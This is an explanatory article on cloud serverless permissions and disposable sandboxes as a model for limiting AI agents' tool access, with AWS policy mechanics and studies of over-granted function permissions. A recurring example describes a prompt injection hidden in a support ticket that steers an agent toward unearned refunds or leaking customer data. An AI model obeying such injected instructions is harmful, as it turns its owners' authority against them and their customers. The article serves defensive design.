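# Serverless Function Permissions and Disposable Sandboxes as a Model for Limiting AI Agents' Tools

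## What is the serverless pattern, and why consider it for AI agents?

In serverless computing, a developer supplies the code, and a cloud company supplies and maintains the machines that run it. The code is written as serverless functions, small programs that the platform runs in response to events, such as a customer submitting a form or a file arriving in storage. Lambda, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a well-known serverless platform. AWS's *Running code with Lambda* explains that when an event arrives, Lambda converts it into a form the programming language can read and passes it to the handler, the part of the code that the developer wrote to process it. When the handler finishes, it can take the next event. Each run lasts at most 15 minutes by default. AWS now calls these programs Event Functions to distinguish them from newer Lambda products, but they work the same way as before.

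Most well-designed functions do one thing. AWS's *Building well-architected serverless applications* uses a sample airline in which one function, ConfirmBooking, updates a record in a table of bookings, and another, NotifyBooking, publishes a message to a notification service. A function's code can update a table only if the function has permission, which comes from its execution role, the identity it runs under. Policies attached to the role list what the function may do. ConfirmBooking's policy allows one action, updating an item, on one table. According to AWS's *Defining Lambda Event Function permissions with an execution role*, a function created in the Lambda console starts with a role that lets it write logs and little else, and the developer adds any other permissions it needs. AWS recommends a separate role for every function, even when two functions start with identical policies,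 because a permission later added to a shared role applies to every function that uses it.

The function then has to prove to the database that it holds the role. Lambda gives it temporary credentials, which are keys that prove the role's identity to other services and expire after a set time, and the function signs its requests with them. A thief who steals these keys can do only what the role allows, and only until they expire, whereas a password or access key stored in the code may keep working for years after somebody copies it. Whoever requests temporary credentials can also attach a session policy, which can narrow the role's permissions for those credentials but never widen them.

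The function runs in an execution environment, which provides isolated memory, processor and file space. Engineers often call this a sandbox. On Lambda, each environment has its own microVM, a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own kernel (the core of an operating system), so environments don't share a kernel or memory. Firecracker, the software that provides these microVMs, runs more than 15 trillion function invocations a month, according to AWS (2026). The platform creates environments as events come in and shuts them down when demand falls. They are disposable in that sense, though one environment may handle many events before it shuts down.

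The serverless pattern is a small program with its own narrow role and short-lived keys, running in an isolated space that the platform eventually throws away. The idea behind the narrow role dates at least from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed least privilege among eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. They wrote that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job," mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. The rule also leaves fewer programs to inspect when someone suspects misuse of a privilege, and it gives designers a reason for where they put barriers. They too used an airline as an example. A reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings but cannot print the passenger list, so when the police ask for the list, the request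 goes to the right level of management.

### Agents, tool calls and borrowed authority

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing tool calls and reading their results. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of some event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The agent searches the mailbox, opens the messages it finds and writes the file, choosing each step after seeing the result of the previous one.

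A tool call is a model's request for ordinary software to do something, such as read a record or send an email. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe the sequence in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. The model sees a set of tool definitions and produces a structured call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments. Host software carries out the call and returns the result, which the model reads before it chooses what to do next. The number of tools available to agents is growing fast. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for one standard, the Model Context Protocol. They also argue that the moment of the call is the right time to decide what an agent may do, because a plan that existed only as text is about to affect something outside the model.

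Suppose that an online shop runs an agent for its support desk. A member of staff types: "Summarise ticket 4812 and refund the customer if delivery was late." The agent has four tools:

- `read_ticket` returns the text of a support ticket.
- `read_order` returns the details of an order, including when it arrived.
- `issue_refund` pays money back to the customer, at most $50 per order.
- `send_email` sends a message, with the agent supplying the address and the text.

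Ordinary software enforces the $50 limit, so a call for $500 fails no matter why the model made it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces a commercial service that enforces limits this way. A company writes rules about tools and their inputs, and a gateway outside the agent's code checks every request against them before allowing or refusing it.

Ticket 4812 also contains a prompt injection, which is text an attacker places in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker might want a refund they aren't owed, or want another customer's details sent to an outside address. They don't need to break into the shop's computers, because anyone can write to a support desk and the agent's job is to read what they write. Surapani and colleagues make the same point about an email inbox, which is both a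 source of information for the agent and a source of hostile instructions.

Computer security had a name for this kind of problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to files there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

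The compiler was a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy explained that it drew authority from two sources, its licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to specify which applied to which file. Limiting the licence to the statistics file would have protected the bills. But a user could still have named the statistics file, which Hardy notes also needs protection. Least privilege would therefore have limited the damage but left the compiler open to the same trick. Hardy proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user who wanted output in a particular file would then have had to give the compiler access to the file along with its name.

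Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy problem, in which untrusted content acts with the user's authority. The attacker in ticket 4812 cannot issue refunds or look up orders, but the agent can. The agent's authority includes everything it can bring about through its available tools and arguments, regardless of what its own role permits. The attacker can use that authority for as long as the injection works.

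One response is to train models to ignore such text. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this useful but brittle against attackers who adapt, and they describe a growing line of work that treats the model as an untrusted component and enforces limits in the system around it. The serverless pattern follows this approach. If a role lacks permission for a request, the database will refuse it whether or not the model detected the attack. On its security blog, AWS advises developers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow, and to choose those permissions by asking how much damage would be acceptable if the agent acted outside its intended use. The pattern's components are also already available. In 2026 AWS began selling Lambda's microVMs directly, one for each user or job, as a place to run code written by users or by AI.

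### What counts as the function?

To apply the pattern to an agent, a designer has to decide whether the function corresponds to the whole session, a single tool, or a single task. This choice determines what gets narrow permissions and what the system discards.

The simplest option is to treat the session as the function. When a user opens a conversation, the platform starts a fresh environment under one role, and the agent does all its work there. AWS sells this arrangement in AgentCore Runtime, its service for hosting agents. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, each user session has its own microVM, which keeps one user's agent away from another user's data. After 15 minutes without activity or eight hours in total, AWS terminates the microVM and clears its memory. Permissions within the session stay wide, however. The execution role covers every operation the agent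 performs, according to AWS's security blog, and the runtime's configuration can't narrow it for a single invocation. The support agent would therefore keep the permissions behind all four tools throughout the session. It would also keep the conversation so far, which includes the attacker's text after the first call to `read_ticket`.

If each tool is a function instead, `read_order` runs under permissions that only let it read orders, and `issue_refund` under permissions that only let it pay refunds. Neither can use the other's credentials. AWS describes a way to build this without writing a new role for every tool. The agent's code requests temporary credentials for each call and attaches a session policy, and the credentials grant only the permissions that both the role and the session policy allow. The session's role still limits every call, so a developer can use both arrangements at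 once. This design discards the credentials, though perhaps not very quickly, since AWS's sample code requests credentials that last an hour. A stricter design would also give each tool its own environment and destroy it after the call. In either design, the model's context has to survive from one call to the next, because the agent needs the order details to decide on a refund.

The most ambitious version treats each task as a function call with its own permissions, which would match the task scope, meaning the tools, resources and arguments that the user's current request requires. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The issue is on GitLab, a site where programmers manage their code and track problems with it. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and have no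 access to anything else on GitLab or in the user's browser session. At the support desk, the permissions would cover only ticket 4812 and the order it concerns, whereas a tool's role would cover tickets and orders in general. Developers can't write such a policy ahead of time because they don't know the task until the user types it. The system has to work out the permissions from the request, and Christodorescu and colleagues list doing so securely among their open research problems.

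The permissions would lapse when the task ended. It is less clear what should happen to the agent's context. In the GitLab case, the user follows up by asking for a summary of issue 745. The system could wipe the context and compute a fresh set of permissions, which is secure, but the agent loses everything it has learned so far. Or it could keep the context and compute the new permissions while the context still contains untrusted text. Saltzer and Schroeder described the general problem in 1975. They called it "a severe complication" when people and programs changed one another's access to files that were in use.

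## How does a serverless function get its permissions?

A developer attaches an execution role to a Lambda function. The role needs permissions policies, which list what the function may do, and a trust policy, which lists who may assume the role, meaning obtain credentials for it. AWS explains that a role needs both kinds of policy because it is an identity and a resource. The function acts under the role as an identity, and other parties can ask to use it as a resource.

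The trust policy for a Lambda function's role names the Lambda service and allows it one action, `sts:AssumeRole`. Lambda can't assume the role without that entry, according to AWS's *Defining Lambda function permissions with an execution role*. The engineers who wrote the role can't assume it unless the trust policy also names them or their account. Instead of writing these policies by hand, some developers use Serverless Framework, a deployment tool that creates a role automatically. All the functions in a project share that role by default, according to Serverless Framework's *IAM Permissions for Functions*.

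When someone invokes the function, Lambda assumes the role, and AWS's Security Token Service (STS) issues temporary credentials (an access key ID, a secret access key and a session token). Lambda puts these in environment variables, which are named values that code can read while it runs. AWS's *Working with Lambda environment variables* lists these variables as reserved, so a developer can't set them. Any other code running in the same environment can also read the credentials, so their security depends on the sandbox.

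To get a file from S3, AWS's storage service, the function's code signs a request with the secret key and sends it to S3. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, AWS then authenticates the requester, works out which policies apply to the request, and evaluates them to allow or refuse it. Every later request goes through the same process.

The requester in this check is a session of the role, not the person whose click or upload triggered the function. If a customer who should see only their own invoices triggers a function whose role can read every invoice, AWS will let the function read them all, and the function's code has to pick out the right one. Hardy's compiler was in a similar position when it wrote to the billing file under its own licence.

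### Who may invoke the function

AWS's *Operating Lambda* distinguishes a function's execution role, which limits what the function may do, from its resource-based policy, which gives others permission to invoke it. AWS uses "resource-based policy" for any policy attached to a resource, such as a function or a storage bucket. According to AWS, Lambda checks both a person's own policies and the function's resource-based policy when a person invokes the function, but only the function's policy when another AWS service does.

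These policies can be quite specific. One of AWS's examples lets the AWS notification service invoke a function for messages on one topic and denies it for messages on another. A second example involves S3 storage buckets, whose identifiers don't include an account number. If a company deletes a bucket, a stranger could create one with the same name and trigger the company's function, so the policy should check which account owns the bucket as well as its name. Developers used to have to add these permissions separately for each caller. In August 2026, AWS (2026) announced support for a single policy covering many callers, with a wider range of conditions, such as the caller's internet address.

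The shop from the previous section could use such a policy to let only its agent's host software invoke `read_ticket`. That would block other callers, but it wouldn't help against the injection in ticket 4812. An agent following an attacker's instructions is still a permitted caller, so only the execution role can limit the damage.

### How AWS combines the policies

AWS refuses every request unless some policy allows it. Several policies may apply to one request, and some of them can only limit permissions that other policies grant. Leaving aside policies attached to resources, the rule is:

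`P = (R ∩ B ∩ S ∩ O) − D`

The symbol ∩ keeps only the permissions that appear in every set, and the minus sign removes whatever is in D.

- P is what the function can actually do.
- R is what the role's own permissions policies allow.
- B is the permissions boundary, a maximum that an administrator sets for the role.
- S is the session policy attached when STS issued the credentials.
- O is the limit that the company sets across its accounts.
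- D is everything that any applicable policy explicitly denies.

If nobody has set a boundary, a session policy or an organisation-wide limit, that set contains every permission and has no effect.

A permissions boundary doesn't grant any permissions by itself. AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* gives the example of a user whose boundary allows only storage, monitoring and virtual machine services. Her only permissions policy lets her create user accounts, which belongs to a different service. The policy and the boundary have no actions in common, so she can't do anything.

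Boundaries are useful when an administrator wants to delegate the job of granting permissions. In an example from AWS, an administrator called María lets a colleague, Zhang, create users as long as he attaches a particular boundary to each one. When Zhang forgets, AWS refuses to create the user until he adds it. A platform team can use the same method to let developers write roles for their own functions. AWS warns that María is in effect trusting Zhang with storage, because he can create a user who has access to it even though his own boundary gives him none. An agent with tools for changing other people's access can likewise have wider authority than its own permissions suggest.

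A session policy works like a boundary but lasts only as long as one set of credentials. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* describes a role that can list, read, write and delete files in a bucket called `productionapp`. The caller requests credentials with a session policy that leaves out deletion, and the session can then do everything the role can except delete files. AWS limits the text of a session policy to 2,048 characters, which is enough to name a few files or folders but not a long list of them.

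A company can set organisation-wide limits with service control policies, which limit the users and roles in its accounts, and resource control policies, which limit access to its resources. According to AWS (2025), every account that uses resource control policies has one that allows everything, and nobody can remove it. A company therefore restricts access to its resources by adding deny statements.

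An explicit deny overrides any number of allows. If the policy on the `productionapp` bucket denies deletion to everyone, the role can't delete files there even though its own policy allows it.

### Two requests from `read_ticket`

Suppose the shop stores each ticket as a file in a bucket called `shop-tickets`, and `read_ticket` runs as a Lambda function. Its role could have this policy:

```json
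{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": {
    "Sid": "ReadTickets",
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-tickets/*"
  }
}
```

The action `s3:GetObject` means reading a file, and the asterisk covers every file in the bucket. The `Version` field gives the version of the policy language, which hasn't changed since 2012. A real role would also need permission to write logs. Without it, the function would still run but leave no record.

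The agent calls `read_ticket` for ticket 4812, and the function requests `4812.txt` from S3. AWS first checks all the applicable policies for an explicit deny and finds none. The company's organisation-wide limits allow S3 requests, and the bucket has no policy of its own. The role's policy allows the function to read any file in the bucket. The role has no boundary and the credentials have no session policy, so AWS allows the request.

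Now suppose that a fault in the code makes the function try to delete the ticket after reading it. AWS refuses the request for `s3:DeleteObject` on the same file because the role's policy doesn't allow it, even though no policy explicitly denies it. AWS calls this an implicit deny. Since January 2026, AWS (2026) has identified the policy responsible for an explicit deny in some error messages. After an implicit deny, the developer has to work out which permission is missing.

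The policy also allows some requests the shop wouldn't want. If injected text causes the agent to call `read_ticket` for ticket 4813, which has nothing to do with the user's request, AWS will allow it. A session policy that limited the credentials to `4812.txt` would prevent this.

### When the resource has its own policy

Policies attached to resources complicate the set expression because they can grant permissions as well as deny them. Within a single AWS account, a permission from either the role's policy or the resource's policy is usually enough. If the policy on `shop-tickets` let the `read_ticket` role delete files, the refused request above would succeed.

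What happens to the other limits depends on whom the resource's policy names. If it names the role, the boundary and the session policy still apply. If it names the particular session, the permission goes directly to the session, and neither the boundary nor the session policy limits it unless one of them contains an explicit deny. The fuller expression for one account is:

`P = ((((R ∪ G) ∩ B ∩ S) ∪ H) ∩ O) − D`

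Here ∪ combines two sets, G is what resource policies grant to the role, and H is what they grant directly to the session. Organisation-wide limits and explicit denies still apply to all of these permissions.

So a session policy can't widen a role's permissions, but a session can still have permissions that its session policy leaves out. Whether it does also depends on how the resource's policy is worded. An administrator can give a role access to a bucket by naming the role as the recipient, or by naming everyone and adding a condition that the requester must hold the role. AWS treats the second like a direct grant, so boundaries and session policies don't limit it. A designer who wants a session policy to hold regardless can include explicit denies, although these use up some of the 2,048 characters.

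When the role and the resource belong to different accounts, policies in both accounts must allow the request. Trust policies and encryption key policies must always grant access explicitly. Requests that go through a private network endpoint may also have to satisfy that endpoint's policy.

### One function for many customers

Suppose a software company sells `read_ticket` to hundreds of shops and keeps all their tickets in one bucket, with a folder for each shop. When the function runs for one shop, it mustn't read another shop's tickets. AWS's *Preventing cross tenant access* describes two ways to enforce this.

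In the silo pattern, the company deploys a separate copy of the function for each shop, and each copy has a role that allows access only to that shop's folder. A bug in the code can't expose another shop's tickets, because S3 would refuse the request. But the company then has hundreds of functions and roles, which AWS says can be difficult to manage and may reach the limits on an account. AWS suggests the pattern for customers on a premium plan.

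In the pool model, all the shops share one function, and its role covers every folder. Each request includes a signed token identifying the shop. The function reads the shop's identity from the token, asks STS for a second set of credentials that cover only that shop's folder, and uses them to fetch the ticket. It can get these credentials by assuming a role with a session policy whose resource is, for example, `arn:aws:s3:::desk-tickets/shop-17/*`. If it then uses them to request a file in shop 18's folder, the request fails, although the function's own role would have allowed it. If the function assumes its own execution role to get the credentials, the role's trust policy has to name the role itself.

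Clever (2019), an education software company, described on its engineering blog how it used session policies like this. It worried that a coding error might mix up its customers' data, but it had thousands of customers, so giving each one a separate AWS account would have been hard to scale.

The pool model already narrows permissions for each request, which is close to what a designer would want for each of an agent's tasks. But the function's code does the narrowing, and it holds the broad credentials the whole time. If the code reads the shop's identity from the wrong place, STS will issue valid credentials for the wrong shop. If a developer forgets to use the narrower credentials, the standard AWS libraries will use the role's keys from the environment variables, and the request will succeed. AWS suggests moving the credential code into a wrapper or shared layer so that developers don't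 have to write it for each function. This should prevent many mistakes, but an attacker who can run code inside the function can bypass the wrapper and use the broad credentials directly.

Two AWS architects presented an alternative in a talk summarised in AWS's *re:Invent 2025*. A separate program, the authorizer, checks the customer's token before the function starts. The authorizer then gets the narrow credentials from STS and passes them to the function. The function also has its execution role, which it uses for resources that all customers share. If that role can't read any customer's folder or obtain credentials for one, the function can reach only the folder whose credentials it received. This seems a better model for agents than the ordinary pool, because the program that chooses the permissions is separate from the one an attacker is most likely to influence.

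Lambda has a tenant isolation mode that never reuses one customer's execution environment for another, so data left in memory can't pass between customers. But AWS's *Tenant isolation* notes that invocations for every customer still use the same execution role. A company that also wants separate permissions for each customer has to set them up itself.

### Google and Azure

On Google's Cloud Run, the developer attaches a service account, which does the job of an AWS role. According to Google Cloud's *Introduction to service identity*, the code gets an access token from a local metadata server and sends it with each request, and Google checks the account's permissions before passing the request on. Like an AWS role, a service account is both an identity and a resource, and Google Cloud's *Configure service identity for services* explains that whoever deploys the code needs access to the account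 to attach it. Google Cloud recommends a dedicated service account for each function. The default is less restrictive than Lambda's, because a function with no account specified uses a general account for the project, which may have the broad Editor role unless the organisation has turned off that automatic grant.

Azure attaches the identity to a larger unit, the function app. Microsoft says the functions in an app share deployment and scaling. The app has a managed identity, and its code gets tokens from a local address. Microsoft says these tokens represent the app, not a particular user, so Azure functions also act under their own authority whoever triggers them. An app can have several identities, and its code chooses one when requesting a token. Developers can separate functions more firmly by putting them in different apps, as Microsoft advises for functions that don't need the credentials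 stored in an app's settings.

According to Microsoft, changes to an Azure identity's roles or groups may also take around 24 hours to take effect, and developers can't force a token to refresh before it expires. If an administrator removes a permission during an attack, the function app might keep it until the next day.

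## How well do developers keep function permissions narrow?

A policy can limit a function to one action on one file, but developers often grant much more. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) compared the permissions in the policies of 789 open-source AWS applications, containing 1,293 functions, with those the code appeared to need. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. In 88.6% of the applications, a single policy covered every function. Only 6.6% relied on separate policies for each function, the approach AWS recommends.

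If a function lacks a permission it needs (an under-grant), it fails, so developers soon notice. A permission it doesn't need (an over-grant) causes no error, so nothing prompts anyone to remove it. Exact policies are also hard to write, partly because AWS has more than 20,000 distinct actions across more than 400 services (Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026, *IAM Policy Autopilot*). Functions can also need permissions that don't correspond to anything in their code. For example, when a function uploads a file to an S3 bucket that encrypts its contents with the customer's own key, S3 makes a request to AWS's key service on the function's behalf, and the function needs permission for that request too.

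Many developers avoid this work by using wildcards, patterns in which an asterisk stands for many actions or resources. `dynamodb:Get*` covers every action in DynamoDB, an AWS database service, whose name begins with "Get". `s3:*` covers every action in S3, and `*` alone covers every action in AWS. Other developers attach managed policies, which AWS writes for common jobs and can later change. Yeboah-Duako and Datta note that in December 2021, AWS accidentally gave a support policy meant to cover only metadata permission to read stored files.

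### Reading a function's needs from its code

Yeboah-Duako and Datta built PrivLess, a static analysis tool, which examines code without running it. PrivLess first has to determine which permissions each kind of request requires. No cloud provider publishes a complete list, so it assembles one from AWS's programming libraries and documentation, giving more weight to the more reliable sources when they conflict. Often the names match. For example, code that calls `s3.getObject()` needs the permission `s3:GetObject`. But the details of the call can change which permission is required. If the code requests a particular version of the file, it needs `s3:GetObjectVersion` instead.

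PrivLess then finds where each function starts, follows its calls into other parts of the code, and records every request it makes through AWS's libraries. Where it can, it also traces the name of the bucket or table back to a fixed value or a setting. This produces the set of permissions each function needs. The over-grant is whatever the developer granted beyond that set.

Before subtracting, PrivLess makes two adjustments. It assumes the application already works, so it drops any inferred permission that the developer didn't grant. It also counts some granted permissions as needed even though it found no code that uses them, in case the function depends on them indirectly. To qualify, a permission must belong to a service the function already uses, and PrivLess must not have found another function in the application using it. A function that only reads data can't gain a write permission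 this way. The first adjustment prevents the study from detecting under-grants, and the second probably hides some real over-grants.

### A task list with five functions

One application in the sample manages a task list. Its five functions all work on a single DynamoDB table and share a policy with six permissions (`PutItem`, `Scan`, `GetItem`, `UpdateItem`, `DeleteItem` and `Query`), although each function needs only one of them.

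| Function | What it does | Permission it needs |
|---|---|---|
| `create` | Adds a task | `PutItem` |
| `list` | Returns all tasks | `Scan` |
| `get` | Returns one task | `GetItem` |
| `update` | Changes a task | `UpdateItem` |
| `delete` | Removes a task | `DeleteItem` |

No function uses `Query`. Each of the five functions has six permissions, which makes 30 grants. The application needs only five of them, so PrivLess recommends removing the other 25, or 83.3%.

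If an attacker takes control of `list` through a malicious package that it depends on, the shared policy lets them read every task and then change or delete them all. If `list` had its own role with only `Scan`, the attacker could still read every task, but AWS would refuse the changes and deletions. The developer hadn't used any wildcards for actions, and all but one of the permissions had a purpose somewhere in the application. The attacker can change and delete tasks because the functions share a role, which has to contain every permission that any of them needs.

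Separate roles wouldn't help much if the attacker took over `delete`, because that function needs `DeleteItem` and its narrower policy would still cover every task in the table.

### What developers granted across the sample

The 789 applications had 538,390 permissions in total and needed 1,896, so in principle developers could remove 99.65% of them. Wildcards account for most of the excess. The 184 applications that used a wildcard for actions had an average of about 2,878 permissions each and together held 98% of the total. The other 605 averaged about 15.

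The medians of nine permissions granted and one needed give a better idea of an ordinary application than the averages for the whole sample, which a few policies with very broad wildcards can dominate. The paper also gives different averages in its introduction (418.75 granted and 1.55 needed) and its results section (683.37 and 2.40).

PrivLess found excess permissions in 47.7% of applications. This figure may be too low, because PrivLess found none in about four in ten of the applications that used action wildcards. It would be surprising if so many functions needed everything that a pattern like `s3:*` allows. The rule that counts some unused permissions as needed may partly explain why it found none.

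Ten applications used `*` for actions, and seven of those also applied it to every resource. An attacker who controlled any function in those seven could do almost anything in the AWS account. Twelve applications had permissions that would help an attacker avoid detection, for example by deleting alarms, and PrivLess found that none needed them. It also found that 93 applications had permissions that could help an attacker gain further privileges, and that 19 of those applications needed them. Yeboah-Duako and Datta sorted permissions into these categories mainly by keywords in their names, so the counts are approximate.

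Their case studies suggest how the excess builds up. In a restaurant ordering application, all 11 functions had every permission in CodeDeploy, a service for releasing new versions of software. Release tools use those permissions, but the functions never did. The CodeDeploy permissions made up 517 of the application's 570 grants. In a photo application, 18 functions had the same seven image recognition permissions, which none of the application's code used.

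These counts cover actions but not how many files or tables each action applies to, so permission to read one file counts the same as permission to read every file in the account. The `read_ticket` policy in the previous section would therefore have no excess permissions, although it covers every ticket in the shop. Yeboah-Duako and Datta counted wildcards in resource names separately and found them in 79.8% of applications. In 354 applications, at least one permission applied to every resource. Not all of these wildcards are mistakes. `shop-tickets/*` is a resource wildcard, and Serverless Framework adds `*` as the resource when a developer turns on tracing, which records how requests move through an application.

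### Do separate roles lead to narrower permissions?

According to the paper's introduction, applications with per-function policies had 3.60 times the permissions they needed, while those with one policy for all functions had 95.94 times. The results section instead reports that developers could remove 41.35% of permissions in the first group and 73.97% in the second, which means the applications had roughly 1.7 and 3.8 times what they needed. Per-function policies were closer to what applications needed by both measures, but the size of the difference depends heavily on how one counts.

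The count can exaggerate excess permissions, as it does for the photo application. The application's 18 functions shared a policy with 29 permissions, and PrivLess concluded that each function should keep 22 of them. The paper counts the 29 permissions once for every function, giving 522 grants, but counts the 22 needed permissions only once, so the application appears to have about 24 times the permissions it needs. For any single function, the ratio is 29 to 22, or about 1.3 times. If the 95.94 figure comes from the same method, much of it reflects the number of functions in each application.

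The comparison is also observational. Only 52 applications used per-function policies alone, while 699 used a shared policy alone. Developers who write separate policies are probably more careful in other ways. Another 19 applications had both kinds of policy, and developers could remove 88.20% of the permissions in these. That is a larger share than in either of the other groups, although Yeboah-Duako and Datta describe the mixed applications as falling between them. With only 19 applications, the higher figure could easily be chance.

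A simpler explanation of the 88.6% figure for shared policies is that all the applications in the sample use Serverless Framework, which gives functions a shared role by default. By contrast, AWS's Serverless Application Model generates a separate role for each function when the developer doesn't specify one. AWS's Cloud Development Kit has methods that create roles with narrow policies, such as one that only lets a function read from a bucket. The study therefore doesn't measure how common shared roles are among serverless applications in general.

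Giving each function its own role by default wouldn't be enough to narrow the permissions. Serverless Framework has a `perFunction` setting that creates separate roles, but by default each role inherits the permissions written for the whole project. If the developer of the task list turned it on and changed nothing else, the project would have five roles with the same six permissions.

The sample has other limits. Yeboah-Duako and Datta took it from public GitHub repositories with at least ten stars, and some of the applications are demonstrations or templates, such as the task list. Companies' private code could be better or worse. Of the 2,244 AWS applications written in languages PrivLess supports, only 886 defined a policy for at least one function in their configuration files, and 97 of those failed during analysis. Some of the excluded applications may have needed few permissions beyond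 the default role.

PrivLess also misses requests that go through third-party libraries or directly over the internet without AWS's libraries. If a function reaches its database only through a third-party library, PrivLess may count all of the function's database permissions as unnecessary. This could explain some of the gap between nine and one.

### Do the reduced policies still work?

Yeboah-Duako and Datta checked whether PrivLess had removed any permissions the applications needed by trying to run five applications with both their original and reduced policies. They used real AWS and LocalStack, a program that imitates AWS on a local computer. They also made requests that the reduced policies should block, and the policies blocked every one they managed to run.

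They report that behaviour stayed the same for 29 of 31 functions on LocalStack and 21 of 31 on AWS. Nine of the 31 wouldn't deploy on AWS, and the 21 include six that failed under both the original and the reduced policies. Of the 16 functions that worked on AWS with their original policies, 15 still worked with the reduced ones. The 31 don't include the photo application's 18 functions, because that application wouldn't deploy on either platform.

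Across the two environments, two functions worked with the original policy but failed with the reduced one. Yeboah-Duako and Datta attribute one failure to a request that PrivLess missed in third-party code and the other to randomness in the application. They argue that running a function once exercises all its code because each function does one job. That seems optimistic, since even a small function may have code that runs only on errors or unusual inputs. The test gives some reassurance about five applications, but it is too small to validate the results for all 789.

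Filieri and colleagues at AWS provide a stronger test of the same general method. Their tool, IAM Policy Autopilot, also infers permissions from code. AWS (2025) released it as open-source software in November 2025. They first tried it on ten small applications, each written in four programming languages. For comparison, they found a minimal policy for each application by removing actions until the application stopped working. The generated policies were sufficient for nine of the ten applications and had, on average, 2.2 to 4.4 times as many actions as the minimum, depending on the language. Even the best selection of AWS's managed policies had 51 times as many actions as the minimum.

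They then tested 12 components of a working chatbot on AWS, replacing each component's policy with a generated one while leaving the others alone. Eleven worked, but the twelfth failed most of its tests because it read a setting through a library that the tool didn't recognise. The developers' policies contained 1.6 times as many actions as the generated ones. That is a much smaller gap than in the PrivLess sample, though it comes from one application and isn't measured against a minimal policy.

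Filieri and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, to write policies for the small applications. Given only the code and a request for a policy, it produced a working one in 25% of attempts. The other attempts often failed because it left placeholders where resource names belonged. When told to use wildcards for names it didn't know, it succeeded in 90% of attempts, the same rate as their tool. The model's policies were also closer to the minimum than the tool's, allowing about 1.4 times as many actions as necessary. But its policies varied between attempts, while the tool gives the same policy for the same code as long as AWS's reference data doesn't change.

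### Blocking other calls at run time

A developer can narrow a policy before release and then widen it months later to fix an urgent problem. *ALPS* (Shin, Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a tool that derives a policy from a function's code and checks the function's requests while it runs. ALPS supports AWS, Google Cloud and Azure.

The first stage of ALPS resembles PrivLess. It breaks a call such as `s3.putObject(params)` into the service, the action and the parameters, then traces the parameters through the code to find the bucket and file. It considers every branch the code might take. It then writes a policy in the cloud provider's format, with a choice of how specific to be about resources.

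In the second stage, ALPS turns the same permissions into an allowlist and uses a language model, which Shin and colleagues trained further for this task, to add checks to the function's code. When the function tries to use a cloud service, the added code looks up the service, the resource and the action in the allowlist. If any is missing, it blocks the call before the request leaves the function. These calls stay blocked even if somebody later widens the function's policy. If a developer changes the function's code, ALPS analyses it again and produces a new allowlist.

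Shin and colleagues ran the analysis on 8,322 functions and report that it succeeded for 94.8%, but the successes they list for each platform and language add up to 7,991, or 96.0%. A function counted as a success if ALPS produced permissions at its most specific level, whether or not anyone had checked that those permissions were correct. The added checks slowed functions by an average of 3.9 milliseconds on AWS, 5.5 on Google Cloud and 7.2 on Azure, and raised running costs by 4% to 7%.

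ALPS's ability to block attacks was demonstrated with a single attack. A function needed access to only one database, but a wildcard in its permissions also let it invoke other functions. The attacker used it to invoke a second function, which wrote malicious data to a different database. After ALPS had processed the first function, that function's attempt to invoke the second one failed.

The allowlist is weaker than a policy in one important respect, because its checks run inside the function they are meant to limit. An attacker who can run their own code there could take the temporary credentials from the environment variables and send requests without the library calls that ALPS checks. AWS would still enforce the role's policy on those requests, so a developer should deploy the narrow policy as well and treat the added checks as a second layer, useful mainly against mistakes and later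 changes to the policy.

### The code has to exist first

All three tools rely on a function's code existing before it runs, so that the permissions it needs can be worked out in advance. Shin and colleagues state that the developer has the full source code and that each function has defined inputs, outputs and logic that limit what it can do.

The assumption works better for actions than for resources. A call to read a file usually appears in the code, but the file's name may arrive only when the function runs. ALPS couldn't reach its most specific level for 331 functions, mainly because the resource name came from a user or another service, or because the call required a wildcard. IAM Policy Autopilot doesn't yet try to work out resource names, such as those of buckets and tables, and uses wildcards instead. According to AWS's blog post introducing the tool, *IAM Policy Autopilot*, its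 policies put working code ahead of minimal permissions, and developers should review and refine them.

Static analysis of the shop's `read_ticket` function could show that the code only reads files, and perhaps that it reads them from `shop-tickets`. It couldn't predict the ticket number, so the policy would have to cover the whole bucket. The same analysis would work on the code behind the agent's other three tools, but it couldn't show which of them the agent will use for a given request, because the model chooses at run time.

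## What does a disposable execution environment protect?

A role limits what a function's code can request from other services. The execution environment limits what the code can reach on its server and how long anything it leaves there lasts. These limits matter on a platform like Lambda because many customers' functions run on the same servers, and any of them might contain a bug or an attacker's code.

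Lambda's main protection is the microVM. A program opens a file or sends data over a network by making a system call, a request to the operating system's kernel. Containers, which package a program with the files it needs, all share the server's kernel. Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) explains that a container gives code direct access to some kernel functions and blocks others. If a permitted function has a serious bug, an attacker may be able to take over the kernel and every container on the server.

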